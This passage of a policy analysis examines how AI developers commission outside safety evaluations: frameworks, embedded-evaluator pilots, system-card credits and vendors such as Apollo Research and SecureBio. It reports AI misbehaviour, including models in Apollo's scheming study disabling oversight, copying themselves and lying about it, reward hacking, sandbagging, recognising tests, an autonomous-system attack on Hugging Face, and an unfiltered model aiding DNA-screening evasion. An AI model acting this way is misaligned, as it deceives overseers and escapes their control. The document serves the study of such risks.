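Anthropic's October 2024 framework had thresholds for weapons of mass destruction and for AI that can do AI research by itself, while Anthropic kept cyberattack capabilities under observation. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework covered all three risks, along with harmful manipulation and, more tentatively, models that might undermine human control. Meta's February 2025 framework was the narrowest, covering only cyberattack and chemical and biological weapons.

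By the end of 2025, a vendor with good biology or cyber tests had at least four possible customers. In the break-even example, four customers were enough to make a new specialism profitable even if each test suite lasted only a year. A vendor interested in manipulation had fewer possible customers, and none of these frameworks set a threshold for emotional attachment.

### OpenAI's requests in 2026

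In May 2026 OpenAI published guidance on what it wants from evaluation reports. It sorted the claims that evaluators test into three types: that a model can do something, that its safeguards work, or that one model outperforms another. OpenAI also asked capability evaluators to run at least a baseline test through Codex, its coding agent, reasoning that users are likely to use the same interface. That reason is good, but the request also encourages evaluators to build their tools around an OpenAI product.

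OpenAI gave much less attention to propensity evaluations, which test what models tend to do. In a footnote, it said the guidance did not try to resolve how outsiders should evaluate misalignment or propensities, and that this needed more work. Vendors got detailed instructions about setup, budget and evidence for capability tests, but only a list of problems that might distort their results for propensity tests.

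Over the next few months, OpenAI became much more explicit about its interest in alignment assessments, and details emerged of an attack by its autonomous systems on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Apollo Research argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Anthropic pledged to bring in embedded evaluators, and on 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to his company too.

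Ten days later OpenAI published its four areas and seven principles for outside assessment. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with external safety experts, wrote the document. According to Constantin, it relies on two definitions. A safety claim is a specific assertion about a model that evidence can test. A safety case combines such claims into a structured argument that the company is adequately managing an activity's risks, and it must state the assumptions, uncertainties and remaining risks.

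The first area is independent review of safety cases, from training to public release. OpenAI expects several assessors to divide this work by expertise. It wants them to judge whether the evidence is sound, whether staff followed the conditions in a safety case, and whether training rewards deception, getting around restrictions, or reward hacking, which means earning a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the intended task.

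The second area is safeguards. OpenAI wants assessors with partial inside knowledge of its systems to test whether its protections withstand attempts to bypass them, and whether they stop models from giving dangerous help with biology or cyberattacks. It also wants authorised tests, under realistic conditions, of how AI agents interact with the controls meant to restrict them. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* credits the American and British government institutes, which had already done some of this work, with assessments of capabilities and biological safeguards that led to concrete improvements.

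Under the principles, developers get time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them, and they may also request redactions. OpenAI says access should let assessors challenge its assumptions and "identify risks we may have missed".

That invitation matters because, in a safety case, the developer decides which claims to make and the assessor checks them. If OpenAI never claims that long-term use leaves people's judgement intact, an assessor who only reviews claims has no reason to study whether it does. An assessor who can also look for missing risks can raise the question, if the terms of access allow enough time and freedom to investigate.

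### The jobs in OpenAI's November pilot

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI gave four organisations specific assignments. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the company as saying the first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, to complement its safety cases. None of the four assignments is mainly about biology or cyberattacks, the two subjects that every framework covered.

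OpenAI set out Apollo Research's four-month job as four claims to test:

- Training did not encourage models to subvert human control.
- Strong tests do not provoke subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

Apollo Research presents the same four points as open questions, such as whether training encourages subversion. It will work in two stages and publish two reports, one on training incentives and one on the remaining points. For the first stage, OpenAI agreed to provide selected models, versions saved during training, relevant training data, monitoring records and researchers who can explain them.

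METR's first job is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding good results. The assignment is limited to that run, but within it METR chooses its own priorities and can look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. The two organisations have also reached a preliminary agreement on a second assessment, which would measure how well OpenAI's monitors catch bad behaviour.

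Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, to judge the scope and quality of OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking. It will study OpenAI's models as well as the tests. It can read some models' unedited reasoning and many past transcripts, and run some of its own tests. It will give its full, unredacted findings to the OpenAI Foundation board's safety committee.

Goodfire works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. Its researchers will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. The work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although Goodfire will also publish findings during the collaboration. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

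Transluce takes no fee for this work, and METR generally declines payment for evaluations too. OpenAI is providing Apollo with the tools and computing power for its tests.

Critics of the pilot have mostly objected to its limits on assessors' access rather than to the topics it covers. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time.

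The most serious complaint came from Apollo, one of the assessors. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quotes Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, as saying OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". If that's right, Apollo might be unable to reach firm conclusions about the other three claims, or about other models. OpenAI would have asked for work on scheming while limiting how much anyone could learn about it. Apollo has the right to describe these limits publicly, so readers should be able to judge how much they affected its conclusions.

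### Anthropic's choice of evaluators

Anthropic has published more about whom it wants as evaluators than about which subjects they should study. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. The technology journalist Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. Anthropic also named SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators, and said it was in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

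Its criteria include expertise and independence. Evaluators need experience assessing advanced models' capabilities and must understand how tests can mislead, for example when a model pretends to accept its training. They should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. These conditions are sensible, but the expertise requirement favours organisations that already test advanced models. A group of psychologists who study emotional dependence might know more about that danger than any existing evaluator and still not qualify.

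Anthropic's payments to Accenture show that the second condition is hard to satisfy. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that the company says pooled or government funding would be better than paying an evaluator itself. A shared fund would weaken the link between one developer and one evaluator, but someone would still have to decide which subjects it supports. If developers decided together, the choices might reflect their common priorities even more closely.

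Google and Meta have made fewer public requests of this kind, but both joined an exercise on misalignment risk with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to non-public information about how the company used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and a public one after the companies approved which confidential details it could disclose. METR designed the exercise to assess whole companies at regular intervals, independently of their product releases.

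### Where the requests agree

The table lists these requests. "Framework" means the developer committed to tracking the risk, which is weaker evidence of outside demand than a call or an assignment. A dash means none of the requests described above covers the subject.

| Subject | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | 2024 call; framework | Framework; September 2026 priorities | Framework | Framework |
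| Cyberattack | 2024 call; framework (under observation) | Framework; September 2026 priorities | Framework | Framework |
| Autonomy or AI research by AI | 2024 call; framework | Framework | Framework | – |
| Deception and other misalignment | 2024 call; METR exercise | September 2026 priorities; November pilot; METR exercise | Framework (tentative); METR exercise | METR exercise |
| The company's own monitoring and safety evidence | METR exercise and reviews | September 2026 priorities; November pilot; METR exercise | METR exercise | METR exercise |
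| Manipulation | 2024 call | Framework until 2025; part of Transluce's pilot | Framework | – |
| Over-reliance, attachment and economic effects | 2024 call | – | – | – |
| Harms from many companies' AI agents interacting | – | – | – | – |

Biology, cyberattacks and misalignment appear in all four columns. A vendor can sell similar biology tests to every developer, but much of the misalignment work depends on an individual developer's training records. Vendors might therefore find biology more profitable, even though developers now talk more about misalignment.

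OpenAI and Anthropic also differ in how they make requests. OpenAI breaks the work into claims and assigns parts to different specialists, while Anthropic describes a more general role for METR, which leaves METR more room to choose its questions. METR's actual freedom to choose will depend on what it can see and whom it can talk to.

Effects on ordinary users have the weakest support. Anthropic's 2024 call covered them broadly, but the later assignments largely omit them, apart from manipulation in Transluce's pilot. Harms from interactions between different companies' agents are missing altogether. No single developer can supply all the systems needed to study them, and each might reasonably see the problem as someone else's responsibility.

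### Do developers lead evaluators, or follow them?

Much of the evidence suggests that evaluators took up the subjects of OpenAI's newest requests before OpenAI asked, which is not what we would expect if these requests directed the field. Apollo Research's September 2026 article on embedded evaluators cites earlier arguments against relying on last-minute tests, including one that METR published in January 2025. Apollo had also called for outside assessments of training runs before OpenAI asked for them, in an article listed in its *Scheming research*.

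In July 2026 METR described how independent researchers could investigate models' propensities after a misalignment incident, including the questions they should answer and the access they might need. In October it published a proposal for assessing a developer's controls, and OpenAI linked to that proposal when it announced its preliminary agreement on monitors. METR seems to have designed this work before OpenAI requested it.

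The evaluators' specialities are older still. OpenAI reports in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* that Apollo tested its o1 model for scheming, while METR tested the model's autonomy and ability to do AI research. OpenAI released o1 in 2024, so by November 2026 it was largely asking Apollo to continue working on a subject Apollo already knew. Early access was not entirely new either. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that outside assessors had received early versions of o3 as well as the final release candidates.

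The order of events can't settle the matter, though. Evaluators may propose work they expect developers to accept, in which case developers influence the proposals before publishing any list. The Hugging Face attack could also have led both groups to the same subject. And a developer that takes up an evaluator's idea still chooses it over others. Transluce, for example, says it works on rogue agents, child safety and manipulation. OpenAI's pilot gives it privileged access for a study of deception, manipulation and reward hacking, but not for one of child safety. OpenAI may not have rejected that subject, since Transluce may never have proposed such a study. Either way, the access will help Transluce build expertise in manipulation but not in child safety.

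On the whole, the evidence suggests that established evaluators helped define the alignment questions that developers now want answered. Developers then decided which of those questions evaluators would get access to study, and how much access they would get. Apollo's complaint fits this pattern, since Apollo had wanted to study scheming for years and its dispute with OpenAI was about how much of the company it could examine.

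Published priorities may have more effect on newcomers. METR and Apollo didn't need a list to choose their subjects, but a firm only now hiring staff has less reason to invest in a subject no developer has mentioned. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says the companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. A good test of the theory is whether new entrants hire mainly for the subjects on developers' lists, but it is too soon to tell because OpenAI published its list less than three months ago.

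The first reports will also make it easier to judge whether OpenAI's invitation to find missed risks has widened the agenda. It will have done so if an assessor reports an unexpected danger and OpenAI grants the access needed to study it, rather than keeping to the original scope. Transluce's list of approved and declined requests should provide some evidence.

None of these documents shows how much developers spend on each subject. The $1 billion figures are for evaluation capacity in general, and OpenAI gives no budgets for its four areas. OpenAI could list safety cases first and still spend most of its evaluation budget on cyber tests. A vendor could also have a confidential contract to study a subject that is on no public list. To compare stated priorities with real demand, researchers would need the value of contracts by subject, the staff time developers spend helping each evaluator,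 and a record of the proposals developers turned down.

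## What system cards show about who tests what

A model's system card reports the tests behind the developer's decision to release it and names at least some of the outsiders who took part. Researchers can therefore compare what developers say they want with the tests that were actually run.

### Most published tests are internal

The most direct count comes from *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference. It links every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the organisation behind it and to that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal, leaving about 166 from outsiders, or roughly two per card. The same outside organisations appear in different developers' cards, and some receive money from developers whose models they help to evaluate.

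A test's funder can be several steps removed from the system card that reports the results. Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker, funded several benchmarks that evaluators later used to test models before release, including LAB-Bench, a set of biology tasks from the nonprofit FutureHouse, and Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. The British and American government institutes used both when they tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Depending on the question, a researcher could credit a test such as LAB-Bench to the governments that ran it, the nonprofit that built it or the grant-maker that funded it.

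According to the ICML paper, the funding comes disproportionately from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and is significantly more concentrated than chance would produce. The comparison with chance is necessary because some overlap is inevitable when a field has few evaluators and few funders. If, in an invented example, ten evaluators each drew two funders at random from a pool of twenty, on average between one and two funders would support at least three evaluators by chance. The probability that even one funder would support six or more is about 0.3%, so a pattern like that would need another explanation.

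Developer demand could explain this pattern, but a donor with a strategy for the whole field would produce the same one. A measure that pools donations, corporate money and government money can't distinguish between these explanations. The map also covers only the funding that evaluators and funders disclose, so a commercial vendor with confidential clients would look less dependent on developers than it is.

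A high internal share isn't necessarily a fault. In *notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, Shlegeris suspects that outsiders should generate only a small part of the facts in a risk analysis and that the company should report the rest. The share also depends on what researchers count. EvalEval, a research coalition that collects public benchmark results, attributes 92% of 134,652 scores to third parties, counting each combination of model, benchmark and metric once. Anyone can run a public benchmark on a released model, but far fewer outsiders can contribute to a system card because much of that work requires access before release.

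The alignment chapter of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) runs to about 23 pages, of which two or three cover outside evaluations. The Future of Life Institute's July 2025 comparison of developers found that OpenAI's reported tests for deception and scheming came only from Apollo Research. OpenAI has since built a large set of its own alignment tests, so outsiders' share of the published work on this subject has fallen even as the subject has become more prominent.

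### The same names on recent cards

Recent system cards and evaluators' own reports name only a few organisations. In the GPT-6 Astra card, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has one section on alignment and another on monitorability, which is how well overseers can detect bad behaviour from a model's reasoning. Apollo Research has a section on alignment. OpenAI also worked with Gray Swan, a security company, on prompt injection, an attack in which instructions hidden in a web page or file take control of an AI agent.

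Some outside testers publish separate reports. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers biological misuse, and UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes attacks on a mock company network with no deliberately planted weakness. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) goes through Anthropic's November system card and lists a METR report on capabilities and a UK AISI section within the alignment chapter. Anthropic reported in July that UK AISI had also tested Claude Opus 5 in cyber exercises.

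The table lists these and two smaller contributions to Anthropic's cards. It is incomplete, so a dash doesn't mean that no outsider did the work.

| Domain | Anthropic's models | OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Center for AI Safety (Mythos 5) | SecureBio (GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| Cyberattack | UK AISI (Opus 5) | UK AISI (GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| AI research by AI | METR (Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5, Mythos 5.2) | – |
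| Deception and other misalignment | UK AISI (Mythos 5.2) | UK AISI, Apollo Research (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Monitorability | – | UK AISI (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Prompt injection | – | Gray Swan (GPT-6 Astra) |
| AI welfare | Eleos AI Research (Mythos Preview) | – |

Public records of outside testing are sparser for Google DeepMind. Apollo Research lists 16 contributions to system cards between August 2024 and July 2026, of which twelve were for OpenAI, three for Anthropic, one for Meta and none for Google. METR did examine Google's internal models in early 2026, but a count of system cards would not include that work because it was not tied to any release.

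The same evaluators appear repeatedly in system cards, often testing for the same risks. UK AISI has tested both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for cyberattack capabilities and misalignment. Anthropic used SecureBio's tests before SecureBio worked for OpenAI. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute listed SecureBio among the outside contributors to Anthropic's biology tests, alongside Deloitte, Signature Science, FutureHouse and Faculty. Nearly all of Apollo's contributions have concerned scheming, deception or sabotage.

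The first three rows of the table correspond to risks in developers' safety frameworks. The cards are organised around the same risks. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), for example, groups its capability assessments under biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, so an evaluator's biology result has an obvious place there. The welfare row is an exception, since none of the frameworks described earlier sets a threshold for AI welfare. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview nevertheless included findings from Eleos AI Research, a nonprofit that studies whether AI systems could have interests of their own.

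Fees from developers can't explain all of this repetition. UK AISI is a government body, and METR says it evaluated Anthropic's recent models without payment. Access is a more plausible influence. In its November summary, METR (2026) describes the arrangement with Anthropic as "an unpaid agreement for AI R&D assessment", so the agreement specified a subject even without a fee. In its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR examined whether the model was dramatically speeding up Anthropic's research and did not try to assess its alignment. It isn't clear from the summaries who proposed that division of work. METR already had expertise in how well models can work on their own, so it may have offered what it does best.

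A vendor's research can also change a good deal while its domain label stays the same. In August 2024 Apollo tested GPT-4o for self-awareness and for reasoning about other people's beliefs. By 2025 it was testing whether models deliberately underperform and whether they recognise that they are being evaluated. A count by domain would put all of this under "scheming". Apollo seems to have been able to take up new questions within its field while working repeatedly for the same developers, but this provides no evidence about questions outside that field.

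### Who covers social impacts

System cards give a poor picture of research by outsiders who have no special access. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) includes this research. It compares 186 reports that developers published when releasing models with 248 later sources, mostly independent papers and leaderboards, on seven topics: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups of people, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content.

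The researchers scored each report on each topic from 0 to 3. A report got 0 if it didn't mention an evaluation, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result with little explanation of the method, and 3 for enough detail to understand the result properly. They adapted these criteria for environmental and financial costs, which developers report as quantities such as computing power instead of benchmark scores. The scores measure how much a report discloses, so a badly designed test could still earn a 3 if its makers described it fully.

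Developers' own evaluations scored 0.77 on average, and third-party evaluations scored 2.64. In a statistical model that allowed for differences between providers and years, third parties' odds of a higher score were about 9 to 106 times developers' odds, depending on the topic. Part of this gap comes from how the researchers built the sample. They found independent papers by searching for each topic, so a paper was included because it had something to report. They included developers' release documents whatever topics they covered, and gave them a 0 for each topic left out. The comparison is therefore good evidence that developers neglect these topics in their release documents, but weaker evidence that third parties do more careful work on any given test.

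The averages for four large developers show which topics their release documents covered:

| Topic | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and representational harm | 1.22 | 1.47 | 2.00 | 1.50 |
| Sensitive content | 1.33 | 1.29 | 2.00 | 1.75 |
| Unequal performance | 0.67 | 1.18 | 1.33 | 0.75 |
| Environmental costs | 0.00 | 0.29 | 1.13 | 2.75 |
| Privacy | 0.11 | 0.47 | 1.27 | 0.50 |
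| Financial costs | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Data and moderation labour | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| Overall | 0.51 | 0.74 | 1.30 | 1.18 |

Coverage of environmental impact has fallen sharply. The average score across all developers was 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022 and 0.18 in the third quarter of 2025. Companies used to publish this information, so the difficulty of measuring it can't fully explain the drop. Coverage of bias has been less steady. Its average score fell to 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025 and rose to 1.09 in the third, but each of those quarters included only 11 to 22 models, so a few releases can change the average a lot.

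Independent researchers covered bias, sensitive content and unequal performance much better than developers did, and can study all three by prompting a public model. They did far less on labour conditions, which only 8% of developers' reports mentioned, because outsiders can't learn how a company treats its data workers from the model's answers. Studying environmental and financial costs also requires information that developers hold. Developers who withhold such information limit what outsiders can study, whether or not they hire evaluators.

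Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people from organisations that develop models. One said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Ten interviews can't show how common this is, but the remark supports the idea that commercial demand affects developers' internal testing as well as what they buy. Independent researchers are also biased towards certain models, mostly American ones, followed by Chinese ones, probably because those are the most popular. They pay much less attention to the rest.

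Reuel and colleagues excluded from their sample reports that UK AISI, METR and Apollo Research had produced in cooperation with developers, because those reports concerned subjects such as biosecurity instead of the seven topics. So evaluators with privileged access were working on different problems from researchers with ordinary access. This could be because developers give access mainly for the risks in their own frameworks, or because evaluators who worry about catastrophic risks seek privileged access and researchers who study bias don't need it.

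### What a count leaves out

Counting tests usually gives a quick test the same weight as a long investigation. In June, METR ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and found that they were no longer hard enough to measure the upper limit of the model's abilities. For Mythos 5.1 in September, METR had ten business days of access and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. Anthropic's system cards included METR's short summaries for Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2.

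METR published its most informative work on the same subject separately, in early November. This longer assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic drew on far more internal information. According to Mowshowitz, METR estimated that AI was making this research about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly up to three times. A researcher who counted only system cards would include METR's short summaries but miss the study that METR recommends for a broader understanding.

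A count of outside evaluations also doesn't show what each one achieved, and the following three could each count as one. SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October and delivered its final report 18 days later. In that time it found that an early version, with OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off, rarely refused requests for help evading DNA-order screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every such request in the test. Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 but still lists that model among its contributions to system cards. UK AISI tested the safeguards of GPT-5.5 but couldn't verify that the final configuration worked, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

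Credits in system cards can also be incomplete. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June and added a credit for the Center for AI Safety's contribution to a virology test two days later, so anyone who counted credits on the first day would have missed it. Evaluators could reduce such errors by disclosing more about each job. *Audit Cards* (2025) recommends that evaluation reports state who the evaluator is, what the work covered, what access the evaluator had and what protected the integrity of the process.

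The most serious gap is unpublished work, such as studies under confidential contracts. Developers also choose what to feature in their cards, as Leicht points out in *The AI Eval Political Economy*. He argues that developers can benefit from alarming results about scheming or cyber skills, because these results imply that a model is powerful. If he is right, system cards may exaggerate the share of evaluators' work that concerns dangerous capabilities.

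Even a complete count would not show who chose the subjects. Suppose the cards for one year contain ten outside evaluations of cyberattack and none of emotional attachment. If evaluators proposed twelve cyberattack studies and no attachment studies, the gap began with them. But the cards would look the same if evaluators had proposed twelve of each and developers had accepted ten cyberattack studies and rejected every attachment study.

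A record of declined proposals would distinguish these cases. The dates of contracts in each domain would show whether vendors hired specialists before or after developers started paying for their work. Evaluators already hold much of this information and could publish it without waiting for developers, although those who have signed non-disclosure agreements may need permission.

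## How vendors paid by developers came to their specialities

If developers' demand creates expertise, vendors should have taken up their specialities after developers began paying for that work. System cards can't be used to test this, because a vendor appears in them only once it has work. The histories of individual vendors go back further, and Apollo Research's is the easiest to follow because it has published its plans, funding and setbacks from the start.

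### Apollo Research before it had customers

Apollo Research (2023) announced its founding in London in May 2023 with the aim of detecting models that appear to share their makers' goals but secretly do not. Its agenda combined behavioural evaluation, which tests how a model acts in a given situation, with interpretability. It included interpretability because a sufficiently advanced deceptive model could fool every behavioural test. OpenAI published its first safety framework seven months later, and deception was not among the four risks it covered.

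Apollo's first money came from donors. Rethink Priorities, a nonprofit, acted as its fiscal sponsor, which let Apollo receive donations before it had a charity of its own. Good Ventures' *Apollo Research — Startup Funding* (2023) records a grant of $1,535,480 that June, made on Open Philanthropy's recommendation. In a funding request on Manifund, a website where donors discuss grants in public, Apollo reported about $500,000 more from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and less than $200,000 from others.

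Comments on that request, Apollo Research's *Hire 3 additional AI safety research engineers / scientists*, anticipated much of the later debate. Evan Hubinger, who with Tristan Hume gave $300,000, wrote that his ideal agenda for a new alignment organisation would look much like Apollo's, but he worried that a small lab would struggle to get access to the best models. Hume liked the subject partly because outsiders could make progress on it without much computing power. Another commenter, Marcus Abramovitch, hoped Apollo would become a nonprofit rather than a company that sold audits.

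Apollo developed its expertise before it had contracts, but its founders had contracts in mind when they chose what to build. They intended from the start to audit developers' models, and were working out how to do so without exposing the developers' secrets. They told donors they planned to turn Apollo into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, within a year. They would consider private investors if evaluations looked profitable and donations fell short.

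Evaluation vendors also had to compete with developers for staff. Apollo Research budgeted $150,000 to $250,000 a year for each new researcher, including overheads, while it said a software engineer at Anthropic in London earned £250,000 to £420,000 before equity. A year later, Apollo Research (2024) reported that some of the people it wanted had taken industry jobs instead. Developers can influence an evaluator without buying anything from it, because the salaries they pay raise the income it needs.

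### The first contracts

By May 2024 Apollo had grown from seven full-time staff to fifteen, with money from seven philanthropic sources and two commercial contracts. The UK government was an early buyer. Its AI Security Institute, then the AI Safety Institute, hired Apollo to help build tests of deception. Before OpenAI released its fine-tuning service, which lets customers train a model further on their own data, Apollo also looked for weaknesses in it.

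In another early job, Apollo advised a developer, which it did not name, on the part of the developer's safety framework about deceptive alignment. Such frameworks would later bring evaluators work.

In December 2024 Apollo published its best-known study, *Frontier Models are Capable of In-Context Scheming*, which tested six models. "In-context" means that a model gets its goal, and the information that its developers want something else, from material it is given during the task. The scenarios gave models such as OpenAI's o1 chances to switch off oversight, copy themselves elsewhere or manipulate data, and then deny it. Several models schemed when the instructions strongly nudged them to pursue a goal. This is much stronger evidence that the models could scheme than that they would in ordinary use.

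The result changed Apollo's plans. Its researchers had set out three ways to argue that a model is safe: it cannot reason about scheming, it could not do much harm by scheming, or its developer could keep it under control even if it schemed. According to Apollo Research's *18-month update* (2024), the study had ruled out the first argument as a general defence. Apollo therefore planned to spend the next six months on tests of harm, particularly sabotage of AI research, and then move on to control. The change would have made sense even without customers.

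Apollo Research was expanding its work with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and beginning partnerships with Amazon and Microsoft. The dates in its paper *A Science of Scheming* show that its system-card work sped up. The first eight of 16 engagements took almost 14 months, from August 2024 to September 2025, while the last eight took less than eight months, from November 2025 to July 2026. Some engagements were also substantial, with Apollo running 14 tasks on GPT-4o in 2024 and 26 evaluations on GPT-5 a year later.

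Working for a developer also widened Apollo's research from detecting scheming to preventing it. Apollo trains no models of its own, so it could not have done this work alone. In September 2025, it and OpenAI published research on whether models scheme less after deliberative alignment, a method that trains a model to reason about written rules before it acts. The method greatly reduced covert behaviour but did not eliminate it, and the models' growing ability to recognise tests made the improvement hard to interpret.

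### Apollo becomes a company

Apollo became a public benefit corporation in January 2026. In its announcement, Apollo Research (2026) cited "quickly growing market demand" for its research and evaluations, which it thought a nonprofit would struggle to meet. Apollo had announced the plan in 2023, so this demand may explain the timing but can't be the whole reason. The investment firm 50Y led Apollo's first funding round. Philanthropy would still support Apollo's governance team and some of its research.

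The new company reserved two seats on its planned six-seat board for "mission directors", who are independent of Apollo and its funders and may put its mission ahead of other considerations. The first was Daniel Kokotajlo, who had been one of Apollo's official advisers since at least April 2024. Mission directors might stop the company from dropping important research for profitable work, but they can't make anyone pay for it.

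Apollo also set up a team to build monitoring products. Its first, Watcher, observes AI coding agents and can block harmful actions as they happen. It is meant for security teams and engineers at any company that runs such agents, so it could make Apollo less dependent on a few developers. It could also lead Apollo to focus more on problems that those users notice, such as an agent leaking passwords. Apollo expects the two kinds of work to support each other, with data from real deployments improving its monitors for scheming.

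Apollo then moved its research away from the service developers had been buying. Its *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) describes a shift from scheming evaluations to a "Science of Scheming". The main questions are now whether future models will have misaligned preferences by default and whether training against those preferences will fail. Apollo has made evaluations its "second priority", arguing that tests of today's models cannot reveal what the next generation will do. A study it published in July found that reinforcement learning of the kind developers use in production makes models more inclined to do whatever they think their grader rewards.

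Apollo made its main service a lower priority while orders for it were rising, which would be unlikely if it only studied what customers asked for. But Apollo still needs to observe many companies' models, and its new questions are about training, which it can examine closely only with a developer's help. OpenAI's embedded pilot, which starts with training incentives, came six months after Apollo set out this agenda.

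### The other half of the agenda

Apollo's interpretability research is a useful comparison because it began with the same founders, donors and concern about deception. By May 2024 the team had published three papers, one of which reported mostly negative results. The team had also kept its work private for six months for fear of speeding up AI capabilities, and found that the lack of outside feedback was a bigger drawback than it had expected.

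In December 2024 Apollo's team was developing a way to break a neural network's parameters into small parts that each do a recognisable job. Apollo observed that most interpretability research followed directions already pursued by frontier AI companies. It wanted to become an outside organisation that would criticise existing methods and try different ones, and it was looking for a large funder to support this.

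By May 2026 Apollo described teams for scheming research, monitoring and governance, but none for interpretability. Lee Sharkey, the co-founder who had led its interpretability work, is now at Goodfire. His team there has continued to develop methods for decomposing parameters, according to MATS's *Lee Sharkey*.

The half of Apollo's agenda that developers bought expanded and the other half moved elsewhere, which is roughly what one would expect if customers decide which research grows. But Sharkey may have left for reasons unrelated to money, and the early negative results would have discouraged some funders anyway. Donors also had a chance to keep the work at Apollo. A later Open Philanthropy grant of $2,178,700 was not restricted to evaluations, and its description, *Apollo Research general support*, lists interpretability as one of Apollo's areas of focus.

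Interpretability has been in demand, as OpenAI's work with Goodfire shows. But Apollo failed to establish an independent critic of the field's methods, and it is hard to see which developer would have paid for one.

### SecureBio in biology

SecureBio was also working on its subject before it had developers as customers. Its researchers contributed to the WMDP benchmark, published in 2024, which measures dangerous knowledge in models and tests a method for removing it. SecureBio's *AI and Biotechnology Risks* lists this work beside the group's advice to government, in which Esvelt, Gopal and Jeyapragasan urged NIST, the American standards agency, to set standards that included rigorous evaluations before a model's release. SecureBio was therefore arguing for standards that would increase demand for tests while it was developing them.

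In 2025 SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety published the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures the ability to fix problems in complex laboratory procedures. According to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the experts on the same questions. The comparison with experts gives the result its force. A donor, Open Philanthropy, helped pay for that comparison with a $37,000 grant to measure how experts perform on the test, recorded in *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* (2025).

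SecureBio then devoted more of its work to developers. Its *2025 in Review* describes projects for them that included collecting expert scores for comparison, checking the quality of evaluations and assessing whole models before release. OpenAI later paid for SecureBio's evaluation of GPT-5.5. SecureBio also began licensing its evaluations to several developers, which it considered a more durable source of funding. Licensing suits biology tests because each new customer costs the vendor little.

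SecureBio initially set its own direction, and its customers then helped determine which services it developed. It also secured a multi-year grant from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), so it did not rely on customers alone for funding.

### Irregular in cybersecurity

Irregular was founded in 2023 as Pattern Labs and has always worked on security. It tested OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and it published SOLVE, a system for scoring the difficulty of hacking challenges. In September 2025 it raised $80 million from investors led by Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures.

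It is harder to say whether demand or expertise came first here, because cybersecurity was a large industry long before anyone evaluated language models. The company could hire people who already knew how to break into computer systems, and developers gave those people a reason to use their skills on AI models. Someone who wanted to measure how AI affects people's judgement over several years would find no comparable industry to recruit from.

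### Epoch AI and FrontierMath

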